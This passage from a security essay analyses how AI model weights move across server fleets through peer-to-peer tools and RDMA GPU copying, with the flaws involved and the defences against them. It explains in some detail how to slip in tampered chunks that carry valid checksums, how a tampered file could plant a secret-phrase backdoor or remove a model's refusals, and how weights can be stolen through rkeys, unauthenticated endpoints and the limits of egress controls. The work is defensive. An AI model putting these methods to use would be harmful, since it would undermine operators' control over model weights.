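The attacker has to control a peer or be able to change traffic between two agents. The agents don't appear to use TLS with each other, so anyone who can intercept their traffic could also change it. The attacker then sends a substitute chunk with a matching checksum. The attack requires no login to Kraken's central services and no user interaction.

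VulnCheck scores the flaw 9.1 out of 10 under version 4 of CVSS and 9.0 under version 3.1, both critical. The second score can be compared with Dragonfly's 5.3, which uses the same version. A large difference between them makes sense because the two attacks require very different access:

| | Dragonfly, as audited in 2023 | Kraken up to 0.1.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each chunk | MD5 | CRC32 |
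| Check on the finished file | SHA-256 of the MD5 digests | None in the agent |
| What the attacker needs | A hand in making the original file, and a way to send the other version | A peer or control of the traffic between peers |
| Reported fix | 2.1.0, which is doubtful | None as of November 17, 2026 |

An altered file spreads more easily in Kraken because the tracker lists agents that have the complete file ahead of the origins, the dedicated seeds. New hosts therefore try agents with altered copies before the origins, whose copies are clean. The altered chunks have valid sums, so they don't cause agents to drop the hosts that send them.

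The record links to issue 638 in Kraken's public bug tracker. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tagged that link as an exploit and noted that a proof of concept exists, but judged that the attack couldn't easily be automated. NVD's *CVE-2026-75625 Detail* (2026) had no separate government score when it appeared in August. In the latest check, on November 17, HOL, a company that tracks flaws in software used with AI agents, found no report of a fixed version and no record of the flaw being exploited in real attacks.

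Uber could add a SHA-256 check just before step 5, which would keep altered files out of the cache. But bad chunks would still spread between agents before that check. Putting a SHA-256 digest for every chunk in the manifest would prevent this, as long as the agent gets the manifest from a trusted source. The final check would still be useful in case someone had altered the manifest.

In the meantime, an operator can compute the SHA-256 digest of each file in an agent's cache and compare it with the file's name. Encrypting the traffic between agents would stop an attacker on the network, but not one who controls a peer.

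### Uber's reasoning in 2019

In *Kraken P2P Docker Image Distribution*, the slides from their 2019 talk, Wang, Liu and Gibb noted that Kraken lacked TLS between peers, then wrote "No need to worry about data integrity". They also explained that an image manifest contains the SHA-256 digest of every layer.

The argument works only if some program recomputes those digests. Kraken's agent doesn't, but the program that requests the image usually does. When Docker downloads an image, it hashes each layer and compares the result with the manifest. *Properly verify manifests and layer digests on pull*, Day's 2015 change to Docker's code, made Docker cancel the download if this check failed. Before that, Docker compared the digests but treated a mismatch as an error in an experimental signing feature instead of cancelling the download, which left it open to interception.

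For container images, Uber's claim was mostly reasonable. An attacker who altered a layer would usually cause a failed download instead of a compromised host. The main exception is the image manifest, which Kraken also distributes as a blob. If a client requests an image by a label such as "v12", it may have no digest to compare the manifest with. A false manifest could then list different layers, perhaps from an old version with known flaws, and each layer would match its listed digest. A client that requests the manifest by digest would detect the change.

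The engineers were comfortable with a checksum for chunks because they assumed they controlled all the peers. But an attacker on the network can alter unencrypted traffic without taking over a peer.

### Programs that load weights directly

If a company packages its weights as a layer in a container image, Docker checks the layer's digest automatically. Many companies instead use a separate tool to download the weight file into a folder for the model server. Unless that tool or the model server checks the file's digest, the chunk sums are the only protection.

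The model server is unlikely to detect a change by itself. A typical weight file begins with a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each array of numbers. The server can check that these positions fit the file's length, but the rest is raw data. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, only 256 of the 65,536 possible bit patterns don't represent ordinary numbers, so almost any altered data loads without an error. Container layers, however, are compressed archives, so careless changes tend to make them impossible to unpack.

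To get the same protection as a container client, the model server needs the expected SHA-256 digest from a trusted source, such as a signed manifest, and must refuse to start if the file doesn't match. If one program checks the file and another loads it an hour later, an attacker on the host can change the file in between. Hashing the data while loading it prevents this. Making the file read-only after the check also helps, unless the attacker has administrator rights.

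Packaging the weights as an image layer has a similar limit. The container software normally checks a layer when downloading it, not each time the container starts, so it may not catch changes to the unpacked file.

### What an altered weight file can do

The crudest alteration breaks the model. Flipping one bit in a bfloat16 number can turn 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10^36, and an error that large can spread through the calculation until every answer is nonsense. The operator would notice quickly, but might have to take hosts out of service during a deployment.

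Smaller changes can make the model worse at particular tasks, such as writing secure code, without affecting ordinary conversation. Testing a release on a few hosts first may not reveal this, because in a swarm one host can receive altered chunks while the hosts running the tests receive the originals. Users would then get worse answers only when their requests reached an affected host, and engineers might attribute the difference to chance.

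An attacker could also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, or to behave normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase. A compromised GPU host already has a full copy of the weights, so the attacker can prepare and test the new version elsewhere before sending any of it.

Getting such a precise change into a swarm is harder than breaking the model. A single array of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, a plausible size in a 70-billion-weight model, fills 32 chunks of 4 MiB. If one of ten peers is hostile, a host that downloads equally from all ten would get only about three of those chunks from it. The resulting mix of original and altered numbers might not have the intended effect. An attacker who controls several peers, or all of a host's traffic, has a much better chance of delivering all 32 chunks.

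Some weight files can do damage before the model runs. Older files for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, are in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when a program opens the file. If the loading program doesn't block those instructions, a few altered chunks could let the attacker run programs on the host and copy every model stored there. Formats that hold only numbers and a header, such as safetensors, avoid this risk, but they don't protect the numbers from changes.

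## Copying weights directly between GPUs

Some model servers now start by copying weights from the GPU memory of a server already running the same model, instead of opening a weight file. They use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. This loads a large model in seconds instead of minutes. But the copied data no longer matches the digest of any file, and the developers of these systems document few checks on who may copy it.

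Copying weights directly between GPUs is fast because it skips storage and the host's main memory, which weights loaded from disk normally pass through before they reach the GPU. According to LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025), which announced a system called R-Fork, loading DeepSeek-R1 takes several minutes from a local disk and up to tens of minutes from remote storage. The network between GPUs can carry hundreds of gigabytes a second.

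### One transfer from start to finish

R-Fork is part of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. A transfer works like this:

1. When a server starts, it registers the GPU memory that holds its weights with its network card. This produces remote keys, or rkeys, which another machine has to quote to read that memory. Registration can take several seconds.
2. A new server needs to find a running one. The operator can name it in the start-up command. LMSYS has also proposed a coordinator, the Planner, which would track which model each server runs, how the server has split it between GPUs, and whether the server is healthy.
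3. The new server sends the running server an ordinary web request. The reply contains the memory addresses of the weights and the rkeys.
4. Each GPU in the new server is paired with the GPU that holds the same part of the model. The new server's network cards read the tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the weights) straight into its own GPU memory.
5. The new server finishes starting up and answers users. Under the proposal, it also registers with the Planner, so later servers can copy from it.

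During step 4, the running server's GPUs and processor do no work for the transfer, so users notice no slowdown, but this also hides a theft from the server's software. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), a study of RDMA security, reports that reads of this kind create no completion event on the machine that holds the data. A peer daemon can log every chunk it sends, but here the software can log only the web request in step 3. To find evidence of the copying itself, the operator would have to check the network card's traffic counters.

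R-Fork can also use NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. The running server then joins a two-member group with the new one and sends the weights itself. This needs no extra software, but it takes GPU time away from users' requests.

### How fast the systems are and what they check

NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* describes a similar system for SGLang and for vLLM, another widely used program for running models. NVIDIA tested it with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, an 806 GiB model, on hosts with eight B200 GPUs each. A new server received the weights and some compiled programs in under 10 seconds. That is at least 86 GB a second, about seven times the capacity of a 100-gigabit link. A 140 GB model would take 1.6 seconds at that rate. The whole start-up took 1 minute 44 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

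Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, built checkpoint-engine to replace the weights in running servers, mainly during training. Updating the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 across thousands of GPUs takes about 20 seconds, according to the project's PyPI page, *Checkpoint Engine*. Newer systems are faster. Mooncake, an open-source project that came out of Moonshot's serving platform, reports that RDMA cut a Kimi-K2 update from 53 seconds to 7.2. vLLM (2026) reports 7.53 seconds on 48 hosts with eight H100 GPUs each, using 32 hosts to train the model and 16 to run it.

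All of these figures come from the developers, who measured speed and not security. Their documentation has little to offer an operator who wants to know what stops a stranger from copying the weights:

| System | What authenticates the requester | Encryption of the weights | Digest check on received tensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Fork | Nothing described | Nothing described | Nothing described |
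| ModelExpress | Nothing described for the transfer; relies on a trusted network | Nothing described for RDMA | Nothing described |
| checkpoint-engine | Nothing described | Nothing described | Nothing described |

Before a transfer, ModelExpress compares an identifier that it computes from the model and the settings that determine the tensors' memory layout. This prevents a server from loading weights in the wrong layout, but it doesn't check whether the requester is allowed to have the weights or whether anyone has altered them.

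NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* cover Dynamo, the larger system that includes ModelExpress. Operators can turn on mutual TLS for requests between Dynamo's components, but NVIDIA's only instruction for the RDMA network is to keep it on the trusted network.

The set-up instructions for checkpoint-engine on PyPI require users to start vLLM in development mode with an interface called /collective_rpc, through which checkpoint-engine updates the weights. vLLM's security documentation describes that interface as "extremely dangerous", because a caller can use it to run arbitrary commands on the server, and tells operators never to turn on development mode in production. The instructions are for a first test on one machine, but if a company copied them into its fleet, an attacker could run commands on any server they could reach.

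ModelExpress also copies kernels, the compiled programs that GPUs run to do the model's arithmetic. NVIDIA writes that the new server "verifies" these files before installing them, but doesn't explain how. If the check only catches transmission errors, a compromised server could supply its own kernels along with the weights.

### Why the file's digest no longer fits

Before a server can use a weight file, it splits, rearranges and often converts the numbers. Each step changes the bytes or their order, which changes the digest.

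If a host splits an 8,192 by 8,192 array of two-byte numbers by columns between eight GPUs, each row takes up 16,384 bytes in the file, and the first GPU gets the first 2,048 bytes of every row. Its share therefore comes from 8,192 separate places in the file. A 4 MiB chunk holds 256 complete rows, so it contains data for all eight GPUs, and no chunk digest corresponds to the data held by any one GPU.

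An operator could in principle collect all eight shares, put the numbers back in order and check the original digest. Quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits to save memory, rules this out. Suppose a server converts weights to an 8-bit format whose largest value is 448, and the largest weight in a block is 0.896:

- The server divides every weight in the block by 0.896 / 448 = 0.002.
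- A weight of 0.5 becomes 250. The nearest values in the format are 240 and 256, so the server stores 256.
- The model later reads this as 256 × 0.002 = 0.512.

Quantization maps every weight between about 0.496 and 0.544 to the same value, 256, so nobody can recover the original bytes. A running server normally holds its weights in this form. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes new interfaces that map each tensor in the published file to a GPU's share and handle processing after quantization. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a program that keeps the quantized weights in GPU memory so that a restarted server on the same host can use them. This cut loading time for a trillion-parameter model from 495 seconds to 0.63. The program keeps running after the server stops, so the weights remain on the host.

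The first server to load a model from storage can still check the file. Every later server copies the weights from another server's GPU memory, and each new copy becomes a source for others. If one host alters its tensors, the change can spread through the fleet, just as an unchecked altered chunk can.

### What a server could hash instead

A company could hash the converted tensors. A trusted host would load the signed file with the same software and settings as the rest of the fleet, compute a digest of each tensor on each GPU, and sign the list. A new server would hash the tensors it received and compare them with the list before answering any users. NVIDIA says a large model has tens of thousands of tensors. At 32 bytes per digest, a list covering 50,000 tensors takes up 1.6 MB.

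The company would need a separate list for every combination of model version, number format, GPU split and software version. The identifier that ModelExpress computes could label each list. The conversion would also have to produce identical bits on every host. If a software update changed the size of the blocks in the example above, the stored numbers would change too, and untampered copies would fail the check. The digest should leave out unused padding in memory, which can differ between hosts even when the weights are the same.

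Hashing the weights on the host's processor would mean copying them back out of the GPUs, which is the slow route that RDMA avoids. The GPUs could hash them instead. Each GPU in NVIDIA's test held about 108 GB, so finishing in 10 seconds would require hashing 10.8 GB a second per GPU. That seems realistic, because two processor cores can compute BLAKE3 at about that speed, and BLAKE3's tree structure lets a GPU hash many parts of a tensor at once.

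Hosts can instead pass on the original bytes, check them against the ordinary digests and convert them locally. This is slower and repeats the conversion on every host, but it needs no extra lists.

Neither method works without changes for a model in training, because its weights change at every step and no publisher has signed them. The training hosts would have to sign new digests after each step with an automated key. The servers could then detect changes made in transit, but an attacker on a training host could sign altered weights.

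In some systems the sender writes into the receiver's memory. The receiver then has to withdraw the sender's write permission before hashing the tensors, because a sender whose rkey still allows writing can change them after the check. A server that only lets others read its weights should register the memory as read-only. Otherwise, anyone with the rkeys could alter a model while it was answering users.

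### RDMA's access keys

An rkey is a 32-bit number. When a read request arrives, the network card makes the following checks, as Taranov and colleagues describe:

1. It verifies the packet's checksums.
2. It looks up the connection number and the sender's network address in its table of open connections.
3. It compares the packet's sequence number with its own counter.
4. It checks that this connection may use the memory that the rkey covers, then reads the requested address.

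None of these steps involves cryptography. The requester has to supply the right numbers, and they all cross the network. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) shows the packet layout for the common Ethernet version of RDMA, which includes the memory address, the rkey and the length. Without encryption, someone who can read the traffic can see all three, as well as the weights.

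Like a digest used as permission, the rkey works for whoever has it. According to *sRDMA* (Taranov, 2021), any endpoint with the rkey can access the memory, although an option called a memory window can tie access to one connection. Unlike the digest, an rkey stops working when the server withdraws it. LMSYS says that in R-Fork the registration lasts until the server removes the tensors or the process ends. A host that received the keys on Monday may therefore still be able to read the weights on Friday, even if the company has since given it other work. Withdrawing the keys also cuts off every other host that is using them.

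By default, ModelExpress registers each tensor separately. To save time, an operator can have it register all the weights on a GPU as one region with a single key. This makes little difference to a host that requests the keys, since it would get them all anyway, but it helps an attacker who has to guess keys.

### ReDMArk and what changed afterwards

In 2019, *A Double-Edged Sword* reported that three popular generations of Mellanox network cards, the ConnectX-3, -4 and -5, handed out rkeys in a predictable sequence. An attacker who saw one rkey could work out others instead of guessing among about 4.3 billion possible values. The attacker also needed the memory address, which could be guessed with methods known from older attacks on software.

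Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) turned such weaknesses into working attacks in *ReDMArk*. They found ten vulnerabilities, which, according to their published source code, included poorly randomised keys, a key generator shared between users, connection numbers assigned in sequence, and a lack of encryption and authentication. The attacks included reading memory without permission, inserting forged packets into other machines' connections, and blocking service.

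Forging packets in ReDMArk required administrator rights on the attacker's machine. A year later, Taranov and colleagues showed that an ordinary user on the same host as the victim could forge them too. RDMA packets identify only the receiving end of a connection, and the network cards they tested let two programs on one host connect to the same receiving end, so the receiver couldn't distinguish their packets. IPsec encryption stopped forgeries from other machines but not this attack, because the attacker's packets went through the same encrypted channel as the victim's. The study assumed that the users shared a network card without the virtualisation that can separate them.

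These results come from 2019 tests of older hardware, and they don't show how the ConnectX-7 cards in NVIDIA's ModelExpress test choose their rkeys. Encryption for RDMA has also become more widely available. Taranov's talk notes that Mellanox offered IPsec for RDMA on its ConnectX-6 Dx card from 2020, and *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that many RDMA cards now include hardware encryption such as Google's PSP, which needs no processor time. Inavolu and Hasan demonstrated another method, MACsec, on separate processors attached to the network card.

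The basic protocol hasn't changed, though. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) describes RDMA as lacking built-in encryption, and Inavolu and Hasan show traffic between GPU hosts crossing the network unencrypted. Inavolu and Hasan also explain that turning on TLS elsewhere doesn't help, because RDMA data bypasses the operating system and any encryption done there. An operator has to buy cards that support encryption, turn it on and confirm that it covers the transfers between GPUs.

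### Flaws in the control channels

An attacker may not need to guess an rkey if the running server hands over the weights on request. In July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a notice about SGLang that included this problem. If an operator had set no API key (a password for programs), a remote attacker could make the server set up an NCCL transfer and then send all its weights. These two steps closely match R-Fork's NCCL method, so the attacker would be using a normal feature that required no login.

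MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) lists SGLang versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. CISA scored the vulnerability 7.5 out of 10 and noted that a proof of concept existed and that attackers could automate the attack. SGLang had no patch when CERT/CC published its notice.

Setting an API key blocks that attack, but the same notice describes a flaw that revealed API keys when the operator had configured only an administrator's key. In vLLM, an API key doesn't protect every function. According to its security documentation, anyone who can reach the server can call the commands that prepare a weight transfer and update the weights, among others. An attacker who can replace the weights in a running server doesn't need to get an altered chunk past any check.

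Several other flaws let attackers run programs on the host because in each case the software accepts network messages without a login and decodes them with pickle, the format that makes older PyTorch files dangerous to open.

- vLLM's link to Mooncake had this flaw from version 0.6.5 until version 0.8.5 fixed it, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025). The affected ports accepted connections on every network the host belonged to.
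- SGLang had it in a module that divides work between hosts, as CERT/CC reported in March 2026.
- SGLang also had it in a backup system for models that spread their parts over many GPUs. CERT/CC reported this in July 2026, again without a patch.

Storing the weights in a safe format such as safetensors doesn't prevent these attacks, because the dangerous data is in the control messages. SGLang's developers have begun replacing pickle, but CERT/CC noted in July that pickle was still on by default. Each flaw affects only servers that use the vulnerable feature and that an attacker can reach.

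### Does an isolated network make up for this?

Developers usually assume that operators will keep attackers from reaching these channels. vLLM's documentation says that all communication between its hosts is insecure by default and that operators must put the hosts on an isolated network. NVIDIA designs Dynamo on the same assumption.

Many companies connect their GPUs through a separate network that their web servers and databases can't reach, which is a serious defence. In the earlier example of 50 GPU hosts among 2,000 machines, the other 1,950 would have no RDMA connection to the weights. Copying from memory can also leave fewer copies on disk, where they might remain after a host moves to other work. LMSYS says R-Fork saves about 600 GB of disk or main memory for DeepSeek-R1.

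The isolation has to cover the ordinary network as well as the fast one. The new server in R-Fork gets its addresses and rkeys through a web request, which may travel over the ordinary network. The transfer software that R-Fork uses also supports plain TCP, so an attacker might not need an RDMA card. NVIDIA's warning about another Dynamo interface applies here: "Network reachability is not authorization." NVIDIA's software for running Dynamo on Kubernetes doesn't include rules that restrict which programs can connect, so the operator has to write them. Rules that the operating system enforces may not affect RDMA traffic, because that traffic bypasses the operating system.

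In a shared cluster, different teams or companies have legitimate access to the same GPU network, so isolating that network doesn't separate them from each other. Inavolu and Hasan list other tenants, rogue switches and wiretaps as threats to unencrypted RDMA traffic.

A compromised GPU host is already inside the boundary and has the right network card. In the earlier example of 40 groups of hosts, each with its own model, if all the groups share a network, an attacker on one host may be able to request the addresses and rkeys for the other 39 models. The servers would keep answering users at normal speed while the attacker copied the weights.

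Encryption wouldn't prevent this, since the compromised host has valid keys. The company has to refuse the request in step 3, before the running server reveals any rkeys, because the server's software has no further chance to refuse once the network card has accepted a valid rkey and connection. As with chunks, refusing the request takes a permission for each model as well as a certificate. Tying each rkey to one connection would stop the host from passing it on.

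## Limiting what a compromised peer can take

An attacker who controls a GPU host can copy the model running on it, however well the distribution system works. The operator can still stop that host from collecting other models from its neighbours, and can make sending any copy out of the company slow and easy to notice. Most of these protections are cheap compared with the hardware they protect, but Dragonfly and Kraken provide few of them by default.

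### Encrypting the file before splitting it

Mutual TLS protects a chunk only in transit. The receiving peer decrypts it and stores readable weights. If the publisher encrypts the file before splitting it, peers store and send ciphertext, which is useless without the key. The peer daemon never needs that key, because only the model server decrypts the weights, when it loads them into the GPUs.

Amazon uses a design of this kind in AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on shared machines called workers. Brooker, Danilov and colleagues (2023), in *On-demand Container Loading in AWS Lambda*, describe how it delivers container images of up to 10 GiB:

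1. When a customer uploads an image, Lambda unpacks it into a single disk image and cuts that into chunks of 512 KiB.
2. It computes the SHA-256 digest of each chunk, mixes in some extra data, and derives an encryption key from the result. It encrypts the chunk with that key.
3. It names the encrypted chunk after a hash of the ciphertext and uploads it, unless the store already has a chunk of that name.
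4. It writes a manifest with the position, hash and key of every chunk, then encrypts the list of keys with another key that belongs to this customer alone.
5. Only workers that run the customer's programs may use the customer's key. Such a worker decrypts the list, fetches the chunks it needs, checks them against the manifest and decrypts them.

Everything in the manifest except the keys stays readable, so the program that deletes old chunks can identify the ones still in use but can't decrypt any chunks. In a model fleet, peer daemons and the coordinator could use the manifest the same way. Lambda's manifests are less than 3 MiB for a 16 GiB image, or at most 96 bytes per chunk. At that rate, a 140 GB model would need a manifest of about 26 MB with 512 KiB chunks, or about 3 MB with 4 MiB chunks.

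Peers still have to check digests, and these must be digests of the ciphertext so that a peer without the key can reject a bad chunk. Some encryption methods, such as AES-GCM, add a short tag that reveals changes. The tag can't replace digests, because anyone who knows the key can produce a valid tag for altered data, and every authorised host in a fleet knows the key. Such tags also often don't stop an attacker who has the key from creating collisions, which is why Brooker and colleagues chose the slower SHA-256.

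Encryption adds some time whenever a server loads the model. Four cores decrypt 140 GB in about 12 seconds. The copy on the host's disk should stay encrypted, so the server must repeat the decryption each time it restarts from disk.

### What equal chunks reveal

Deriving the key from the content is called convergent encryption. If two customers upload the same chunk, Lambda derives the same key for both and produces the same ciphertext, so it stores one copy without either customer sharing a key with the other. This saves Amazon a lot of storage, because about 80% of new uploads contain no new chunks, and in the rest an average of only 4.3% of the chunks are new.

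Anyone who can compare the names of encrypted chunks can tell which chunks have the same contents. Suppose a company builds a secret product on a public model and leaves some of its layers unchanged. A competitor who knows how the company derives its keys can encrypt the public model the same way and look for matching names in the company's manifest. Matches between two versions of a secret model would also show how much had changed. The competitor can't use this to work out unknown weights, because a 4 MiB chunk holds about 2 million numbers and nobody can try every combination. A short settings file is easier to guess, and if the only unknown part is a six-digit code, an attacker needs at most a million attempts.

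Mixing a secret value, called a salt, into the key derivation prevents anyone who doesn't know the salt from making these comparisons. Lambda uses a salt for reliability instead. If thousands of images depend on one popular chunk and it becomes corrupted, they all fail together, so Lambda varies the salt over time and between data centres to keep several separate copies. Brooker and colleagues also decided against compressing chunks before encryption, partly because the compressed size would reveal something about the contents.

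Manifests commonly list the SHA-256 digest of each chunk. If a company uses convergent encryption and derives each key from that digest alone, anyone who can read the manifest can decrypt the model. A company that adds convergent encryption to an existing system therefore has to remove the old manifests or use a secret salt when deriving the keys.

Most model fleets don't need convergent encryption. Training changes nearly every weight, so successive versions have few chunks in common, whereas the large savings in Lambda come from customers who repeatedly upload nearly the same software. A publisher can instead encrypt each model once with a random key. All the peers then hold identical ciphertext and can still share chunks, but equal chunks in two different models have different ciphertext.

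### Who can still read the weights

Encryption brings back the central check that peer-to-peer distribution removes. A key service can decide for each host and each model whether to release the key, and it can record the decision. It sends only 32 bytes to each of 200 hosts, while the peers move 28 TB of ciphertext. It should release a key to the model server's identity, not the peer daemon's, and only for requests from the GPU network. (Anthropic's systems similarly reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations.) If the key service fails, running servers continue but new ones can't load a model, so the company needs more than one copy of the service. An attacker who takes over the service gets every key but still has to collect the ciphertext.

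The weights are readable again once the server has loaded them. An attacker with administrator rights on the host can take the key from the server's memory or copy the weights from the GPUs. Withdrawing the key later doesn't help if the attacker has saved it. Direct copying between GPUs bypasses the encryption because it copies the decrypted weights.

Confidential computing aims to close this gap with processors and GPUs that shield their memory even from the host's administrator. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of Anthropic's targets, lists a study of whether the company could use this technology throughout a model's development as a candidate project in February 2026. The study was not among the projects Anthropic listed as ongoing in April.

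Encryption works very well for hosts that have the file but don't run the model. The 21 hosts that had left the authorised group in the earlier example, and a batch server that downloaded the model by mistake, would hold 140 GB of ciphertext. The former members have to discard their keys when they are reassigned, which is much quicker than finding and deleting every chunk.

### A swarm for each model

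In the earlier example of 50 authorised hosts among 2,000 machines, closing the swarm means an attacker can download the model only from the authorised hosts instead of from any machine. The yearly chance of a break-in on at least one machine that can supply the model falls from 86% to 4.9%.

Two components have to enforce membership:

- The coordinator compares the name in a host's certificate with the model's membership list, and gives out peers' addresses only to members.
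- Each peer makes the same comparison on the connection that carries the chunks.

Both the coordinator and the peers need to check that a requesting host is on the membership list. If only the coordinator checks, an attacker who already knows a peer's address can contact that peer directly. If only the peers check, outsiders can still learn from the coordinator which machines hold the secret model and are therefore worth attacking. A publisher can sign the list so that an attacker who takes over the coordinator can't add hosts to it.

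If each of 40 groups of 50 GPU hosts runs its own model, giving each group a separate swarm also shrinks the network the operator has to watch. Only 98,000 host-to-host connections are possible within the groups (40 × 50 × 49), so firewalls can block more than 97% of the nearly 4 million possible in an open fleet. A firewall rule that mistakenly allows traffic may go unnoticed for months, because everything keeps working. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes automatic tests that catch this kind of mistake in new infrastructure code by checking that machines can't send each other traffic when they aren't supposed to.

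Separate swarms hardly slow a rollout, since hosts exchange only chunks of files that they both need. They do add administrative work, because someone has to maintain 40 lists, and a host that changes groups has to leave one swarm, delete its chunks and join another. A company could instead use just two trust levels, for example one for 38 released models and one for two unreleased models. An attacker on an ordinary host could then take 38 models but not the two most valuable.

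Keeping all 40 models on the same few seeds can defeat the separation, because an attacker who takes over one seed gets every model. This setup is convenient, since the models together take up only 5.6 TB, but the operator should give the most secret models their own seeds or encrypt the files so that no seed can read them.

Adding a host to a swarm gives it the weights, so the company should control additions as strictly as it controls staff access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a procedure in which an employee who needs access to weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. A company could likewise require one person to request each change to a swarm's membership list and a second to approve it. Requiring approval for each chunk download would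 be impractical, because a rollout to 200 hosts involves millions of them.

### Why a cap on each sender fails

An operator might limit how fast each peer can send. In the copying-time formula, T = S / min(B, k·b), this reduces b, but a thief can make up for it by using more peers, k. With a cap of 100 megabits a second per peer and a 10-gigabit link at the receiving end, a 140 GB copy takes:

| Peers used | Combined rate | Time |
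|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 Gbit/s | 3 h 7 min |
| 10 | 1 Gbit/s | 18 min 40 s |
| 50 | 5 Gbit/s | 3 min 44 s |
| 100 | 10 Gbit/s | 1 min 52 s |

With 100 peers the cap makes no difference, because the thief's own link is the limit.

A cap on upload speed low enough to stop the thief would slow the company's own rollouts even more. For a thief downloading from 50 peers to need a full day to copy the weights, the operator would have to cap each peer at about 0.26 megabits a second. During a rollout, all 50 hosts share that upload capacity, so each would download at about 0.26 megabits a second on average and the rollout would take 50 days. With k peers, the thief can download k times as fast as a host in a rollout, because the thief downloads when nobody else does.

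A quota works better than a speed limit. A host needs each version of a model only once, so the company could let it download 1.2 times the file's size, which leaves room for failed chunks. Peers would then refuse further requests until an administrator resets the count. They would have to record what they send in a shared tally, or a thief could use up a separate quota at each peer. A quota stops a host from downloading the same model repeatedly for someone else, but not from taking its one permitted copy.

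### Limiting what leaves the fleet

A thief has to collect the weights inside the network and then send them out. Peers speed up the first step but not the second. If all outgoing traffic passes through a boundary with a limit of E, the second step takes S / E, however many peers supplied the chunks:

| Outbound limit | 35 GB | 140 GB | 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4 min 40 s | 18 min 40 s | 4.4 hours |
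| 100 Mbit/s | 47 min | 3.1 hours | 1.9 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 7.8 hours | 31 hours | 18.5 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 3.2 days | 13 days | 185 days |

The table includes a 35 GB column because a thief can quantize the weights before copying them out. Quantizing from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually makes the model only slightly worse.

Such low limits are practical because text is much smaller than weights. Suppose each of 50 hosts produces 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second at about 4 bytes each. Together they send 2 MB (16 megabits) a second, though formatting may multiply that several times. A thief who used all of that capacity would need about 19 hours to copy 140 GB of weights, but no customer would receive an answer in that time and the company would surely notice. If the operator sets the limit 25% above normal traffic and the thief uses only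 the spare capacity, the copy takes more than three days.

The margin shrinks as a service gains customers, because the volume of outgoing text grows and the file stays the same size. A separate limit for each host helps. At 50 KB a second, one host would need 32 days to send 140 GB. But a thief who controlled 20 hosts could divide the file between them and finish in under two days, so the operator also needs a limit on the total. Models that produce images or video need far higher limits, which weakens the protection.

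The boundary has to surround every machine that can get the weights, including any web server that can download chunks from a GPU host. Limiting the GPU hosts alone is therefore enough only if the swarms are closed or the files are encrypted. Someone might also bypass the boundary by copying the weights to a different cloud storage account at the same provider. Anthropic lists technical controls that prevent staff and programs from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

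### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has written more openly than most developers about outbound limits for weights. In May 2025 it announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls and called them more unusual and experimental than its other security measures, most of which followed established practice. The controls limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks like a theft. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even a thief who had seriously compromised its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out before being noticed. Working on the controls had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

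In February and April 2026, Anthropic described the controls as making the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than the original aim. None of these descriptions gives the limit in bits per second, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Outbound limits were still among the ten controls in the August 2026 report. According to ai.rud.is, the company blacked out caveats on six of the ten without saying which six.

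Anthropic also raised the possibility in 2025 that weights might one day have to stay on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. On May 5, 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. On October 19, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and that it planned to run inference (answering users with a trained model) in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put little effort into the matching physical security. A host that answers customers has to exchange some data with the outside, so it can't be completely cut off, but its connections could be few and slow.

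### Comparing transfers with planned deployments

A deployment system knows which hosts should receive which model and when. A company can compare this plan with what actually moved and investigate every difference. Several components can supply records, and each sees something different:

- The source store sees only the first download.
- The coordinator sees which hosts ask for peers, but not what they download afterwards.
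- The key service, if there is one, sees which servers ask to decrypt a model.
- The peers see the requests for chunks.

A careful thief would have a host contact the peers directly, without asking the coordinator. Only the peers can record such a request, so their logs matter most.

A compromised peer can leave entries out of its own log, but honest peers still log their side of each transfer. Suppose an attacker on host 17 wants a model that host 17 doesn't run, and downloads it from ten peers in another group. Even if the attacker also controls one of the ten, the other nine together have records of sending about 126 GB to host 17. The attacker can avoid those records only by taking the whole copy from the compromised peer, where the attacker already had access to it. The honest peers must send their log entries to another machine immediately, so that someone who breaks into them later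 can't delete them.

Receivers can keep records too. If host 17 records receiving 14 GB from host 42 but host 42 has no entry for the transfer, one of the records is wrong. If both hosts are compromised, both can omit the transfer, and only the network switches' byte counts would show it.

The comparison has to be made for each receiver, because one stolen copy adds only 0.5% to the total traffic of a rollout to 200 hosts, and ordinary failed downloads might add more. The logs needn't be large. Logging one line per chunk produces 6.7 million lines per rollout, or about 1.3 GB at 200 bytes each, while logging one summary line per connection produces about 2,000 lines.

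A decoy can produce a clearer alarm because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. Anthropic uses such decoys, called honeypots. In a swarm, the decoy could be a file of random numbers that has an attractive name but isn't part of any deployment. Any request for it deserves immediate investigation.

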